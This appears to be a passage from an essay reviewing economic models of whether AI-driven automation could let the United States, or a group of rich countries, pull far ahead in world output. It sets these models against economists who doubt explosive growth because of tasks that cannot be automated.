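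The same formula implies that rich rivals would stay close to the leader. A country where machines cost 25 percent more relative to labour than in the leading country would be delayed by about a year. Latham-Proença also counts China among the leaders. His model is therefore better evidence that a group of rich or heavily industrialised countries would pull away from the poor than that one country would pull away from everyone. Assuming a fixed delay may be too optimistic for the poorest countries, since some countries still haven't fully adopted electricity.

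Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, found a larger advantage for the United States. Their model divides the world into 17 regions and lets investment move between them. With ordinary progress in automation, the United States produces 14.4 percent of world output in 2100 and China 14.9 percent. With what they call transformative AI, the American share is 25.3 percent and the Chinese share 16.9 percent. In the model, investment goes to the United States because production there is the most automated, while regions with cheap labour adopt late. Earlier work by two of the three found that this would raise American output in 2050 by 71 percent but leave world output almost unchanged.

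Benzell and colleagues call the result American economic hegemony, but a 25 percent share is only half what Davidson's argument requires. The forecast is also very sensitive to birth rates. Using the United Nations' 2024 population forecast instead of its 2017 one cuts China's share in 2100 by 10.7 percentage points, almost exactly as much as transformative AI adds to America's.

### Economists who expect no such acceleration

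Many economists doubt that AI will bring the rapid growth this scenario depends on. Yusuf (2025), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI*, notes that new technologies have transformed economies without always making workers more productive, though he thinks AI could make them more productive and that countries with better digital infrastructure would gain most. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* examines forecasts of 30 percent annual growth, which would double the world economy every two to three years. It calls them useful thought experiments but finds their methods limited. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, accepts that AI could change the world but rejects forecasts of explosive growth. AI has improved a great deal since the last two essays were written, but no economy has come close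 to growing 30 percent a year.

The main economic reason for doubt is that the tasks machines can't do limit total output. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and machines take over four-fifths of them at almost no cost. If all the workers move to the remaining fifth, output can rise about fivefold, but it then stops growing until machines can do more of those tasks. Davidson avoids this limit by assuming that AI and robots can do physical work as well as mental work. On that assumption, even the White House economists expect explosive growth.

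Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether automation will be complete, and how soon. If automation remains incomplete, one country is very unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. If AI added 1.5 percentage points a year to American growth, which is near the top of mainstream estimates, and nothing to growth elsewhere, the United States would need about 74 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.
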